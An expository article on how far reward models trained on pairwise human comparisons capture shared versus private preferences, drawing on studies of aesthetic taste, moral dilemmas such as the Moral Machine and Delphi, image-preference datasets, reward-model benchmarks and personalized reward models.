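In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned about two pairs of options. In one pair, both options sometimes brought a reward, and in the other, both sometimes brought a punishment. Afterwards, people tended to choose the better punishing option over the worse rewarding one. They seem to have learned which option was better within each pair and then wrongly relied on that when comparing options from different pairs. Comparing a reward model's scores across prompts can mislead in the same way.

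Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that a common currency can be used during learning. Some learning algorithms adjust an agent's tendency to act without estimating what each action is worth, but they do so in response to a total reward that combines different goods in one unit. A system trained by RLHF fits this description, since the score shapes the policy during training and the policy then generates text without using the score.

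Sripada also separates the claim that the brain contains a currency from the economists' claim that people choose as if they were maximizing one quantity. A reward model depends only on the second claim, because it requires only that a set of scores can reproduce people's choices, however the brain produces them. A neural currency would not guarantee that such scores exist, because the value the brain assigns to an option could shift with the context.

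#### Choosing by one value at a time

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale for comparing different values. In their example, a university compares two candidates by h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work, and by teaching rating out of 10. One candidate scores 62 and 4, and the other scores 40 and 7. The choice is easy if only one of these measures matters. If both matter, Walasek and Brown think there is no common unit for weighing 22 points of h-index against 3 points of teaching, so people have to choose by one value or count how many values favour each option.

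On this view, Arrow's theorem can apply within one person, with the person's values in place of voters. Walasek and Brown use this to explain why people reverse their preferences when the context changes. They expect many reversals to disappear if an experimenter tells people which value to use. Developers do something similar when they tell labelers what to put first, so labelers without any general scale could still make consistent choices. The argument is indirect, since Walasek and Brown offer it as a better explanation of known inconsistencies and accept that the absence of a universal scale is hard to prove.

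A group can also choose in an orderly way even when no member has compared the options as wholes. Hayden and Niv give the example of a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and does so poorly. The scouts signal their estimates and attract followers to their sites until one site wins. A score fitted to many labelers' preferences could likewise combine qualities that no single labeler had weighed together.

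### Shared and private taste

Judgements of beauty are useful for studying disagreement because people can differ without anyone being mistaken. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced a way to measure how much they differ. Participants rate the same items on two occasions. Some of the variation in their ratings comes from shared taste, where everybody prefers the same items. Some comes from private taste, where particular people consistently like particular items more or less than other people do. The rest is mostly noise, which researchers can distinguish from private taste only because it changes between the two sessions.

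Leaving aside people's general tendency to give high or low ratings, the private share of taste is

private share = V(private) / [V(private) + V(shared)]

where V is the variance from each source. Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgements of faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings. Their participants were 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. About half of them rated the items by their own taste, with these results:

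| Source of variance | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Private taste | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Private share | 36% | 74% |

The private shares rise to 44% and 79% if a general tendency to rate generously also counts as taste.

These shares look very different from the agreement rates for labelers, but it is possible to convert them. If ratings follow a bell curve and two sets of ratings have correlation ρ, they put a random pair of items in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The variances above then imply how well various sources would predict which of two items a woman rates higher:

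| Source of the prediction | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Her own ratings from the other session | 79% | 76% |
| Another woman's ratings | 67% | 56% |
| The average ratings of a very large group | 75% | 64% |

Each woman's own choices were almost as consistent for paintings as for faces, so most of the additional disagreement about paintings reflects lasting differences in taste. The average predicts a woman's choices better than another individual's choices do, because averaging removes that individual's noise and private taste. A single score can therefore be a better predictor of someone's choices than another person's choices are, even where three-quarters of taste is private.

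Leder and colleagues asked the remaining women to rate the items as other people would. The private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces and from 74% to 68% for paintings. Asking labelers to judge for users in general might raise agreement in the same way, but labelers would then be reporting what they think other people like.

#### Where private taste comes from

Laura Germine and colleagues (2015) studied private taste in faces among 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins. They attributed most of the differences in taste to each person's unique experiences and a smaller share to genes. Upbringing may matter more for other images. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reports that the environment family members share helped explain how typical a person's taste in abstract images was. If private taste in answers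 resembles private taste in faces, a labeler's background would predict only a little of it, and developers would need many choices from each labeler to learn it.

Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of images by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. People agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and works of art. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports that Vessel and Nava Rubin had earlier found more agreement about pictures of real scenes than about abstract images. They attributed this to the meanings that people share, which may also explain the 2018 result. Most people associate similar things with a beach, but each may associate something different with an abstract pattern. Written answers are full of shared meanings, so on this account people should agree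 about them more than about abstract art.

### Choosing between generated images

Developers also collect pairwise comparisons of images that AI systems generate from text descriptions. Labelers judge both how beautiful an image is and how well it fits the description, so these datasets connect research on taste to reward models.

For Pick-a-Pic, Yuval Kirstain and colleagues (2023) recorded the choices of people using a web application to make images for themselves. Human experts predicted these choices correctly 68% of the time, and a model trained on the data did so 70.5% of the time. A score can beat an individual for the same reason that an average of many people's judgements can. The figures are not quite comparable with agreement rates for forced choices, since users could also declare a tie. Annotators for ImageReward, another dataset from 2023, agreed with one another about 65% of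 the time.

How much annotators agree depends on which images they compare, as it does with text. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), annotators ranked images that different generators made from the same description. They agreed less when two generators were of similar quality and more when one was much better.

The next version, *HPSv3* (2025), shows how dataset construction can remove disagreement. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs and reached what the developers call an 80% convergence rate. Prospective annotators then had to match the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Someone who generally agreed with the reference answers on 72% of pairs would fail about 70% of the time. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, except for images from the generator Midjourney, where the developers used choices recorded on the chat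 platform Discord.

The developers trained the score on pairs with annotator confidence above 95%. If confidence means the share of annotators who chose the same image, only unanimous pairs qualify, because even 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. The filter leaves 1.17 million comparisons with clear labels. A model trained on them gets little information about images that divide people, and its accuracy on similarly filtered pairs would be weak evidence of how far people's tastes agree.

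### Moral judgements around the world

The largest set of moral comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and users chose the outcome they preferred. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

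The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than that of old ones. When one side must die, that gap means users spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%, a large minority for one of the strongest preferences in the data. By the formula for labelers, two random users facing the same dilemma would agree at least 62% of the time.

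Almost 493,000 users also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women favoured sparing female characters, though women favoured it more strongly.

Preferences varied more by country. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, which consists largely of Latin American countries, had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker preference for humans over pets. Awad told MIT News that people agreed on the main preferences to some degree, but that groups and countries differed in how strongly they held them. The researchers standardized each preference before clustering the countries,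 so a small absolute difference between countries could count as much as a large one.

#### Problems with the method

Awad and colleagues warn that the participants, who were self-selected, may not represent their countries. The dilemmas also left out the uncertainty about who would die that real drivers and cars always face.

A more basic objection is that people were forced to choose between the two sides. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most did so when the sides differed in characteristics such as sex or social status. The original choices may therefore show how people discriminate when they have to, even though they would rather not. Labeling forms that don't allow ties have the same defect.

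A widely shared preference can still be unacceptable as a rule. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction between people based on personal features such as age. A reward model trained on the Moral Machine's data would learn to make that distinction.

#### The same direction, different weights

In 2020 Awad and colleagues published responses from 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. About 81% accepted diverting a trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but only 51% accepted pushing someone in front of it. In every country, respondents found diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing someone, even though respondents overall split almost evenly over whether pushing was acceptable.

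The theory of morality as cooperation predicts similar agreement. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) define moral rules as solutions to problems of cooperation. They identified seven kinds of behaviour that these rules should favour, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies and found 962 cases in which people's judgement of the behaviour was clear. People regarded it as good in 961 of them. The exception was Chuuk, a Micronesian society where people admired open theft as a display of dominance.

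This is close to unanimity, but only about whether each behaviour is good when considered alone. The count doesn't cover what people should do when helping a relative means dividing something unfairly. Ethnographers also tend to record a society's prevailing norms, which can hide disagreement among its members.

People who agree only on which qualities are good may still make many of the same choices. Suppose each person gives each of many qualities a random weight between 0 and 1, independently of everyone else, so that all they share is the view that every quality is good. The cosine of the angle between two people's weights is then about 0.75, an angle of about 41°. By the same geometry as in the example of accuracy and warmth, they agree on about 77% of pairs, compared with 50% when weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Labelers who agree about three-quarters of the time might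 therefore share little more than a view of which qualities make an answer better.

### Comparing taste, style and morals

Researchers have measured agreement in ways that make the raw figures misleading side by side:

| Judgement | Measure | Result | If people had nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty of faces | Private share of taste | 36% | 100% |
| Beauty of abstract paintings | Private share of taste | 74% | 100% |
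| Generated images, ImageReward | Two annotators choose the same image | About 65% | 50% |
| Young against old lives | Gap in chance of survival | 49 points | 0 points |
| Cooperative behaviour | Records in which people call it good | 99.9% | About 50% |

The first four results correspond to a 67%, 56%, about 65% and at least 62% chance that two people make the same choice. The figures for taste and morals overlap, and the two kinds of taste differ more from each other than faces do from the moral dilemma. The last result can't be converted this way because it counts societies' approval of single behaviours, not individuals' choices between two options. The 34% for Osgood's evaluation factor doesn't belong in the table because it measures how closely ratings on different adjectives vary together, which could be high even among people who disagree about everything they rate.

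It is harder to tell how much people agree about style, because few of these experiments isolate it. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* cites evidence that people reliably prefer symmetry and curved outlines, but also reports that individual differences commonly explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgements. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, 22 classical singers performed melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and listeners differed greatly in which performances they liked. Labelers of text often disagreed over length and format.

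On moral questions, people agree most about whether a kind of behaviour is good and least about which of two conflicting goods should take priority. In taste, they agree most about faces and landscapes and least about abstract art. But each figure depends on how researchers chose the items. Leder and colleagues selected faces and paintings that varied widely in appeal, because a set of equally attractive faces would have made the share of private taste look larger. The Moral Machine paired characters to isolate one difference at a time, so users often had little else to judge by. A dataset of ordinary chatbot requests has its own mixture of easy and hard pairs, so these percentages cannot be applied to it directly.

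## Whether the score predicts new people and new subjects

A reward model could match its training comparisons just by learning what a few dozen labelers happen to like. It would then predict other people's choices no better than chance. Researchers have tested for this with new labelers, with subjects and languages missing from the training data, and with pairs in which neither answer contains a mistake.

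### Labelers the model has not seen

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the group left out. Guessing would get 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when they predicted new labelers' choices (19.6 points, compared with 22.4).

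This shows that the score didn't simply memorize individual labelers' tastes. But the new labelers came from the same pool of contractors as the old ones and worked on the same kinds of prompts, over 96% of which were in English. A score that had learned a taste shared by the whole pool but nobody else would also have passed the test.

Anthropic's 2022 project allows a comparison between groups of people who differ more. Its reward models learned from the choices of crowdworkers, who had little guidance, and the company's researchers then judged about 320 of the same pairs. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. The difference is too small to be reliable with so few pairs, but pooling many people's choices should produce such a difference, as with the ratings of faces and paintings.

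The researchers also tested their models on comparisons they had written to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model picked the intended answer 86% of the time, while people in another group's study averaged 75%. Three of its errors were confident, all involving honesty. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model scored a fluent account of the Electoral College with the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Anthropic had not expected crowdworkers to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A score that generalizes well from these labelers' choices will also reproduce their mistakes about accuracy.

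### Whether the size of the gap means anything

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula also predicts how often people will pick that answer, and a reward model is calibrated if the predicted rates match people's actual choices. With a calibrated model, labelers pick the higher-scoring answer in about 80% of pairs whose scores differ by 1.4 points.

Anthropic's researchers plotted accuracy against the gap in score between two answers. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, since labelers picked the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the gap implied.

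The researchers don't explain the difference, but the mixture is harder to learn because the model has to infer from each prompt which standard applies. Until it can, conflicting examples keep the gaps between its scores small. These models went through the data only once, so training may have ended before the gaps reached their proper size.

Good calibration is evidence that the logistic curve, which developers had assumed mainly for convenience, describes people's choices on average, but it is weaker evidence about any particular pair. Suppose a model predicts 70% for a large set of pairs, and labelers split 90 to 10 on half of them and 50 to 50 on the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated on the set, even though its prediction is off by 20 percentage points for every pair. Good calibration is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that scores often differ clearly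 when labelers are divided.

#### Why accuracy falls as answers improve

Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in three batches of increasing quality. The answers in the first batch came from the starting model. For the second, an earlier reward model selected the best of several candidates, usually 16. The answers in the third came mainly from policies already trained with RLHF. The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

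Better answers tend to be closer together in quality, so the model could judge them just as well and still be right less often. If every pair in a batch had the same score gap and the model were calibrated, 74% accuracy would correspond to a gap of 1.05 points and 67% to a gap of 0.71. Anthropic's researchers suggest that telling sophisticated answers apart may also require more ability, and that the training data contain few excellent answers to learn from. They also found that calibration gets worse at high scores, so smaller gaps probably don't explain the whole fall in accuracy.

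### Learning from votes on internet forums

A larger test of transfer uses votes from people who never saw a chatbot's answer. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from three websites: the discussion site Reddit, the question site Quora, and StackExchange, where people answer each other's technical questions. For each post, they drew two replies at random and labeled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from each site, and another on StackExchange's mathematics board alone.

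They then tested the models on other people's data. One test used visitors' votes on Arena, the chatbot-ranking site. Another used questions with checkable answers, and two used standard test sets for reward models.

| Training data | Arena votes | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
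| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

The model trained only on votes about mathematics did about as well as the one trained on every StackExchange board, even at predicting which chatbot answer an ordinary visitor would choose. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer across domains.

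Two things could explain this striking result. Voters on a mathematics board reward answers that are correct, complete, clear and relevant, and those qualities matter almost everywhere. The tests may also measure mostly those qualities. RewardBench and RM-Bench contain many pairs in which one answer is wrong, so a model that recognizes bad answers will do well on them even if it can't predict taste. On Arena votes, where taste matters more, the result is a modest 62.9%.

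Nor will any expression of approval do. Reddit's voters barely helped to predict Arena's, perhaps because votes there also reward jokes and early replies.

A network can't learn what a good cover letter looks like from votes about algebra. It must have learned something about that in pretraining, and training on the votes determined which of the qualities it could already recognize would count toward the score. This is good evidence that pretraining supplies the concepts and comparisons only weight them.

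### More data helps with errors but not with taste

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the loss on 12 test sets as the amount of training data grew.

The loss fell steadily for models of every size on tests of error detection, which pair a sound answer with one that contains an inserted factual error or is well written but off the subject. On questions with correct answers, such as coding and science problems, the largest model improved on every test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on a few and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest model didn't improve on any.

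On tests of people's or AI judges' preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement for models of any size, and sometimes the loss rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly responsible. Early in training, their models correctly predicted 82% of forum votes for the longer answer but only 57% of votes for the shorter one. Further training raised accuracy on votes for the shorter answer, so the scores came to depend less on length. Some of the preference tests reward length, so a model that stops rewarding it will do worse on them.

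To check this, the team corrected the results for length, lists, headings and bold type. The largest model then generally beat the 7-billion-parameter one, as expected if size helps, but more data still didn't help. They call this an open question. Their results suggest that style can't be the whole answer, because the correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, whose labelers worked under strict quality control, and the loss didn't fall there either.

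Disagreement among people also limits how far the loss can fall, but predictions of Arena votes had not reached that limit. With the correction for style, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 direct human comparisons predicted 63.3% of the votes, and one trained on about 800,000 comparisons from another collection predicted 66.2%. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on the larger collection reached 68.1%. People's choices between chatbot answers therefore follow some patterns that can be learned from direct comparisons but not from forum votes.

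#### Forum votes as preparation

Preference model pretraining means training a reward model on data such as forum votes before training it on human comparisons. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using StackExchange, Reddit and edits to Wikipedia. The reward model then needed fewer human comparisons, and the pretraining worked better with pairs than with longer rankings. The study had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested the model on material of the same kind.

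Wang and colleagues tested the same idea with more data and broader tests. For their 72-billion-parameter model, training first on forum votes raised accuracy on Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7% when followed by about 7,000 human comparisons, and from 68.1% to 68.9% when followed by about 800,000. The gain on competition mathematics problems was much larger, from 69.9% to 77.2% with the smaller set. Training on forum votes again improved the models' judgment of correctness more than their prediction of what Arena visitors like.

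### Other languages

Reward models also transfer between languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model trained in one language to improve a system that writes in another. It reports consistent benefits on summaries and open-ended conversation, whether the score guided reinforcement learning or only selected the best of several outputs. Human evaluators compared the improved system with one that had used no preference data. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average than models trained on comparisons in the target language.

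Neither result would be possible if the score depended on English wording. The network seems to represent qualities such as relevance or rudeness in a form shared across languages. But a Spanish speaker and an English speaker may both prefer a relevant summary to a rambling one and still disagree about how directly a chatbot should criticize their work. An improvement over a system without preference training could come entirely from the qualities they agree on. To find out whether the score transfers between cultures, researchers would have to test it on choices that people in each culture made about their own requests.

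### Creative writing without mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes WritingPreferenceBench, the most direct attempt to separate taste from correctness. It contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, from poems and fantasy stories to advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of its three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

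| Type of model | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Fourteen general language models acting as judges | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Three reward models that write out reasoning first | 64.6% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

The ranges include English and Chinese results as separate figures. Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly learn to detect objective errors, and that judging taste may require explicit reasoning.

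Their evidence for the role of reasoning is weak. They give 81.8% as the accuracy of reasoning reward models, but only one of the three reached it, and only in English. The same model got 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two got between 50% and 63%. General language models that reason before answering did no better than those that don't. The successful model's training data may explain its result.

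*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists what looks like the same model at only 57.1% on Arena votes, below several competitors. The paper gives another model in the same family exactly the same figure, which may be a copying error.

The finding about scalar models is stronger but also needs qualification. One of the four, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to a second model's in every genre, so one of the two sets of results may be a mistake. A third, RM-Mistral, was right on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, which is far better than chance and as good as one of the reasoning models, so scalar scores can capture some literary taste.

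The benchmark also tests a particular kind of taste. The annotators had eight hours of training on a scale that put originality above competence, so a reward model fitted to ordinary users' choices could fail simply because ordinary users like predictable stories. The preferred and rejected texts also differ in more than how well they suit that taste. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length.

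### Images

Scalar models do better on comparisons of generated images, which also involve taste. CLIP, a network that measures only how well an image matches its description, predicted about 61% of the Pick-a-Pic choices without any training on preferences, while PickScore, the reward model fitted to those choices, predicted 70.5%. So checking whether the image showed what the user had asked for was enough to get about half of PickScore's advantage over guessing. The rest must come from qualities such as composition, colour and the absence of deformed hands, only some of which are matters of taste.

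Models varied in how well they predicted other people's choices. The reward model trained on the ImageReward dataset predicted about 61% of the Pick-a-Pic choices, no better than CLIP. In tests published with Human Preference Score v2, PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, predicted 62.9% of the ImageReward choices, compared with 65.1% for ImageReward's own model and 65.3% for a single human annotator. PickScore may transfer better because Pick-a-Pic is several times larger than the ImageReward dataset.

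### Moral judgements

The best-known attempt to predict moral judgements about new situations is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Like a reward model, it learned from many people's judgements and gave one answer for everybody. The team fine-tuned a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, and Delphi replied to new situations with short verdicts such as "it's rude". It could also pick the more acceptable of two actions.

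People who checked Delphi's verdicts on new situations approved of about 92% of them, compared with about 52% for GPT-3 without special training. Delphi's verdicts also changed appropriately with the circumstances. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong.

Users soon found inputs on which Delphi failed. In one widely shared example, it rated committing genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". It could still score 92% because the test situations resembled the training data, while users were searching for phrases that would produce absurd verdicts. Most everyday situations also have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, which is much easier to predict than how people will choose when two duties conflict.

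Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself. They argued that an average of crowdworkers' judgements describes what those people think, but Delphi presented it as a verdict on what is right. Delphi also gave no sign of disagreement among the crowdworkers. The Delphi team answered that the system was a research prototype meant to describe people's judgements, and that nobody should use it for advice. That reply is harder to make for a reward model, because developers use its score to decide how a system will behave.

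### Competence and taste in current benchmarks

High scores on reward-model benchmarks can mislead, because most benchmarks test correctness. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that, of the benchmarks it uses, only the set of Arena votes captures users' open-ended preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) deliberately excludes subjective preferences. For most of its prompts, a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

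The best model that Malik and colleagues list averaged 84.1%. It succeeded on 98.4% of the prompts that test whether an answer stays on the subject, 96.7% of those about safety, and only 66.3% of those with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". That last figure is for picking the best of four answers, which is harder than picking the better of two. If errors in the scores follow the Bradley–Terry curve, the same model would be right on about 86% of pairs.

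*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a score adapts when users want different things. For each task, language models wrote four acceptable answers in different styles and four versions of the prompt, each calling for one of the styles. For example, a formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the legal meaning, while a casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose the suitable answer in 70% of pairs and ranked it first among the four about 49% of the time. Language models also produced the labels, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so the results show how well reward models follow instructions about style more than how well they predict human choices.

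One scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, appears in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Study | What makes an answer better | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | It is correct, relevant or safe | About 87% (converted) |
| Zhou and Li | Its style suits the prompt | 64.7% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | Trained annotators found it more creative | 53.1% |
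| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | Trained annotators found it more creative | 52.0% |

The first figure comes from converting best-of-four results with the same formula. It excludes prompts with several equally correct answers, which the benchmark scores differently.

Human choices show a similar but smaller difference between mathematics and general requests. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on prompts from an Arena-style site, counting only pairs with a clear human winner. A proprietary model predicted 87.5% of the winners for mathematics and 74.2% for generic prompts, and a public model predicted 70.8% and 59.6%. The samples contain only 120 and 376 pairs, but chance would not easily explain the difference for either model. Coding answers can also be right or wrong, but the two models predicted only 73.9% and 57.3% of the winners for coding, about the same as for generic prompts.

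The forum experiments give a rough estimate of how much of the score's success comes from competence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics votes was 12.9 points better than guessing on Arena votes. A model of the same size trained on hundreds of thousands of direct human comparisons was 16.2 points better. Qualities that people reward in a mathematics answer therefore account for up to four-fifths of the advantage. The share is uncertain because only the second figure includes the correction for style, and because what counts as a clear explanation is partly a matter of taste, even in mathematics.

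Taste contributes less, although people do share some of it. If the annotators of WritingPreferenceBench had shared no standard, no model could have predicted 82% of their English choices or 73% of their Chinese ones. Most scalar reward models have not learned that standard, and they can reduce their training loss a great deal without it, just by recognizing which answer in a comparison is wrong.

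## Whether the score is one quality or a mixture of several

A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum. If φ(x, y) is the network's list of d numbers for an answer y to a prompt x, and w is the list of weights, the score is

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The weights define a direction in a space with d dimensions, and the score measures how far an answer lies along it. Pretraining has already placed answers in this space, perhaps with polite and rude ones on opposite sides and with accuracy and relevance varying along other directions. Fitting the score therefore mostly means choosing one direction among concepts the network already represents. Training the whole network moves the answers too, but scores fitted to votes about mathematics also work on general conversation, which suggests that much of the arrangement comes from pretraining.

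Every scalar reward model has such a direction, so finding one doesn't show that the score measures a single quality. A student's average grade is also one number, though it combines French with physics. The score would come close to measuring one quality if accuracy, kindness and good style rose and fell together in the answers people compare. It would be a mixture if these varied separately and their importance depended on the person or the request.

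### Splitting the score into components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to recover separate ingredients from ordinary comparisons, without asking labelers about humour or safety. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a network on both answers in each pair and record the list φ for each answer.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list. The result, z, is an arrow from the rejected answer to the chosen one.
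3. Apply principal component analysis to all the arrows. This finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Use each direction as a list of weights w, which makes it a scoring function of its own.

They used about 550,000 pairs, with labels from both people and AI systems, and tested the first 100 components on two benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a single score on the same data. The features φ came from two existing reward models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

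| Test | 2B: single score | 2B: best component | 8B: single score | 8B: best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat pairs | 46.7% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |

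The first component did best overall on RewardBench, roughly matching the trained score. But other components did much better on particular criteria, especially with the smaller model. A network can therefore contain information about humour that barely affects its overall score.

The first component's success is less informative than it looks. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair turns z into −z, but principal component analysis depends on products of z with itself, which stay the same. Apart from a preliminary step that centres the data, the components therefore don't depend on which answers people preferred. The labels are needed only to decide which end of a component is the good one. Luo and colleagues try to derive why the first component should resemble the trained score, but their derivation requires a certain constant to be positive, and the constant is −¼. With the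 right sign, the equation's only solution gives every answer a score of zero. A more likely explanation is that the features came from reward models, whose earlier training had already spread answers out along the direction that people prefer.

They also used the test data to pick the best component for each criterion. Each narrower criterion had only slightly more than 80 pairs, so the best of 100 useless components would reach about 65% by luck. Luck can't explain the 96% on humour, but it may have enlarged some of the smaller gains.

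In a further test, the team gave the method five labeled pairs for each narrow criterion and weighted the 100 components by how well each one fitted those pairs. With the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy across the criteria rose to 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the trained score, which received no labeled pairs. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from the labeled pairs and a smaller part from the components. With the larger model, the components reached 93.1%, the better of two sets of random directions 87.5%, and the trained score 84.4%.

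Some of the criteria are correlated. Storytelling, humour and linguistic creativity drew on much the same components, and storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with each of the other two. Its correlation with scientific rigour was −0.35. Lists of named criteria are also incomplete. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measured how close a reward model's representation of an answer was to the typical representation for each of several known preferences. Some answers were close to one of these, but others were far from all of them, and it remained unclear what determined the scores of those distant answers.

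### A separate set of weights for each person

If the score mixes several qualities, labelers may weigh them differently. Low-rank reward models try to learn those weights. They give person u the score

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 r₁(x, y) + w_u2 r₂(x, y) + … + w_uK r_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the K basic scores r₁ to r_K, and only the K weights differ from person to person, so a new user needs to give only a few comparisons instead of thousands. If K is 1 and all weights are positive, everyone ranks answers identically, as with an ordinary reward model.

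*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that this method predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, the dataset with participants from 75 countries, while a single score predicted 62.5%. On the Reddit summaries, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%.

The PRISM result has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model the method had started from. They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the error affected the published numbers. Their experiments cover conversations, so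 they don't show whether the smaller gain on summaries was real.

Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that splits each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations didn't help even for people with at least 250 comparisons. For new people, personal weights fitted to five comparisons were 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights alone. The shared weights were about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model, including for people whose comparisons weren't used to fit them.

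Studies disagree about how many dimensions help, largely because they used different kinds of labelers:

| Study | Whose choices | Dimensions that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025 | Language models imitating PRISM participants | About 6 |
| Barreto and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated raters with random likes and dislikes | At least 32 |
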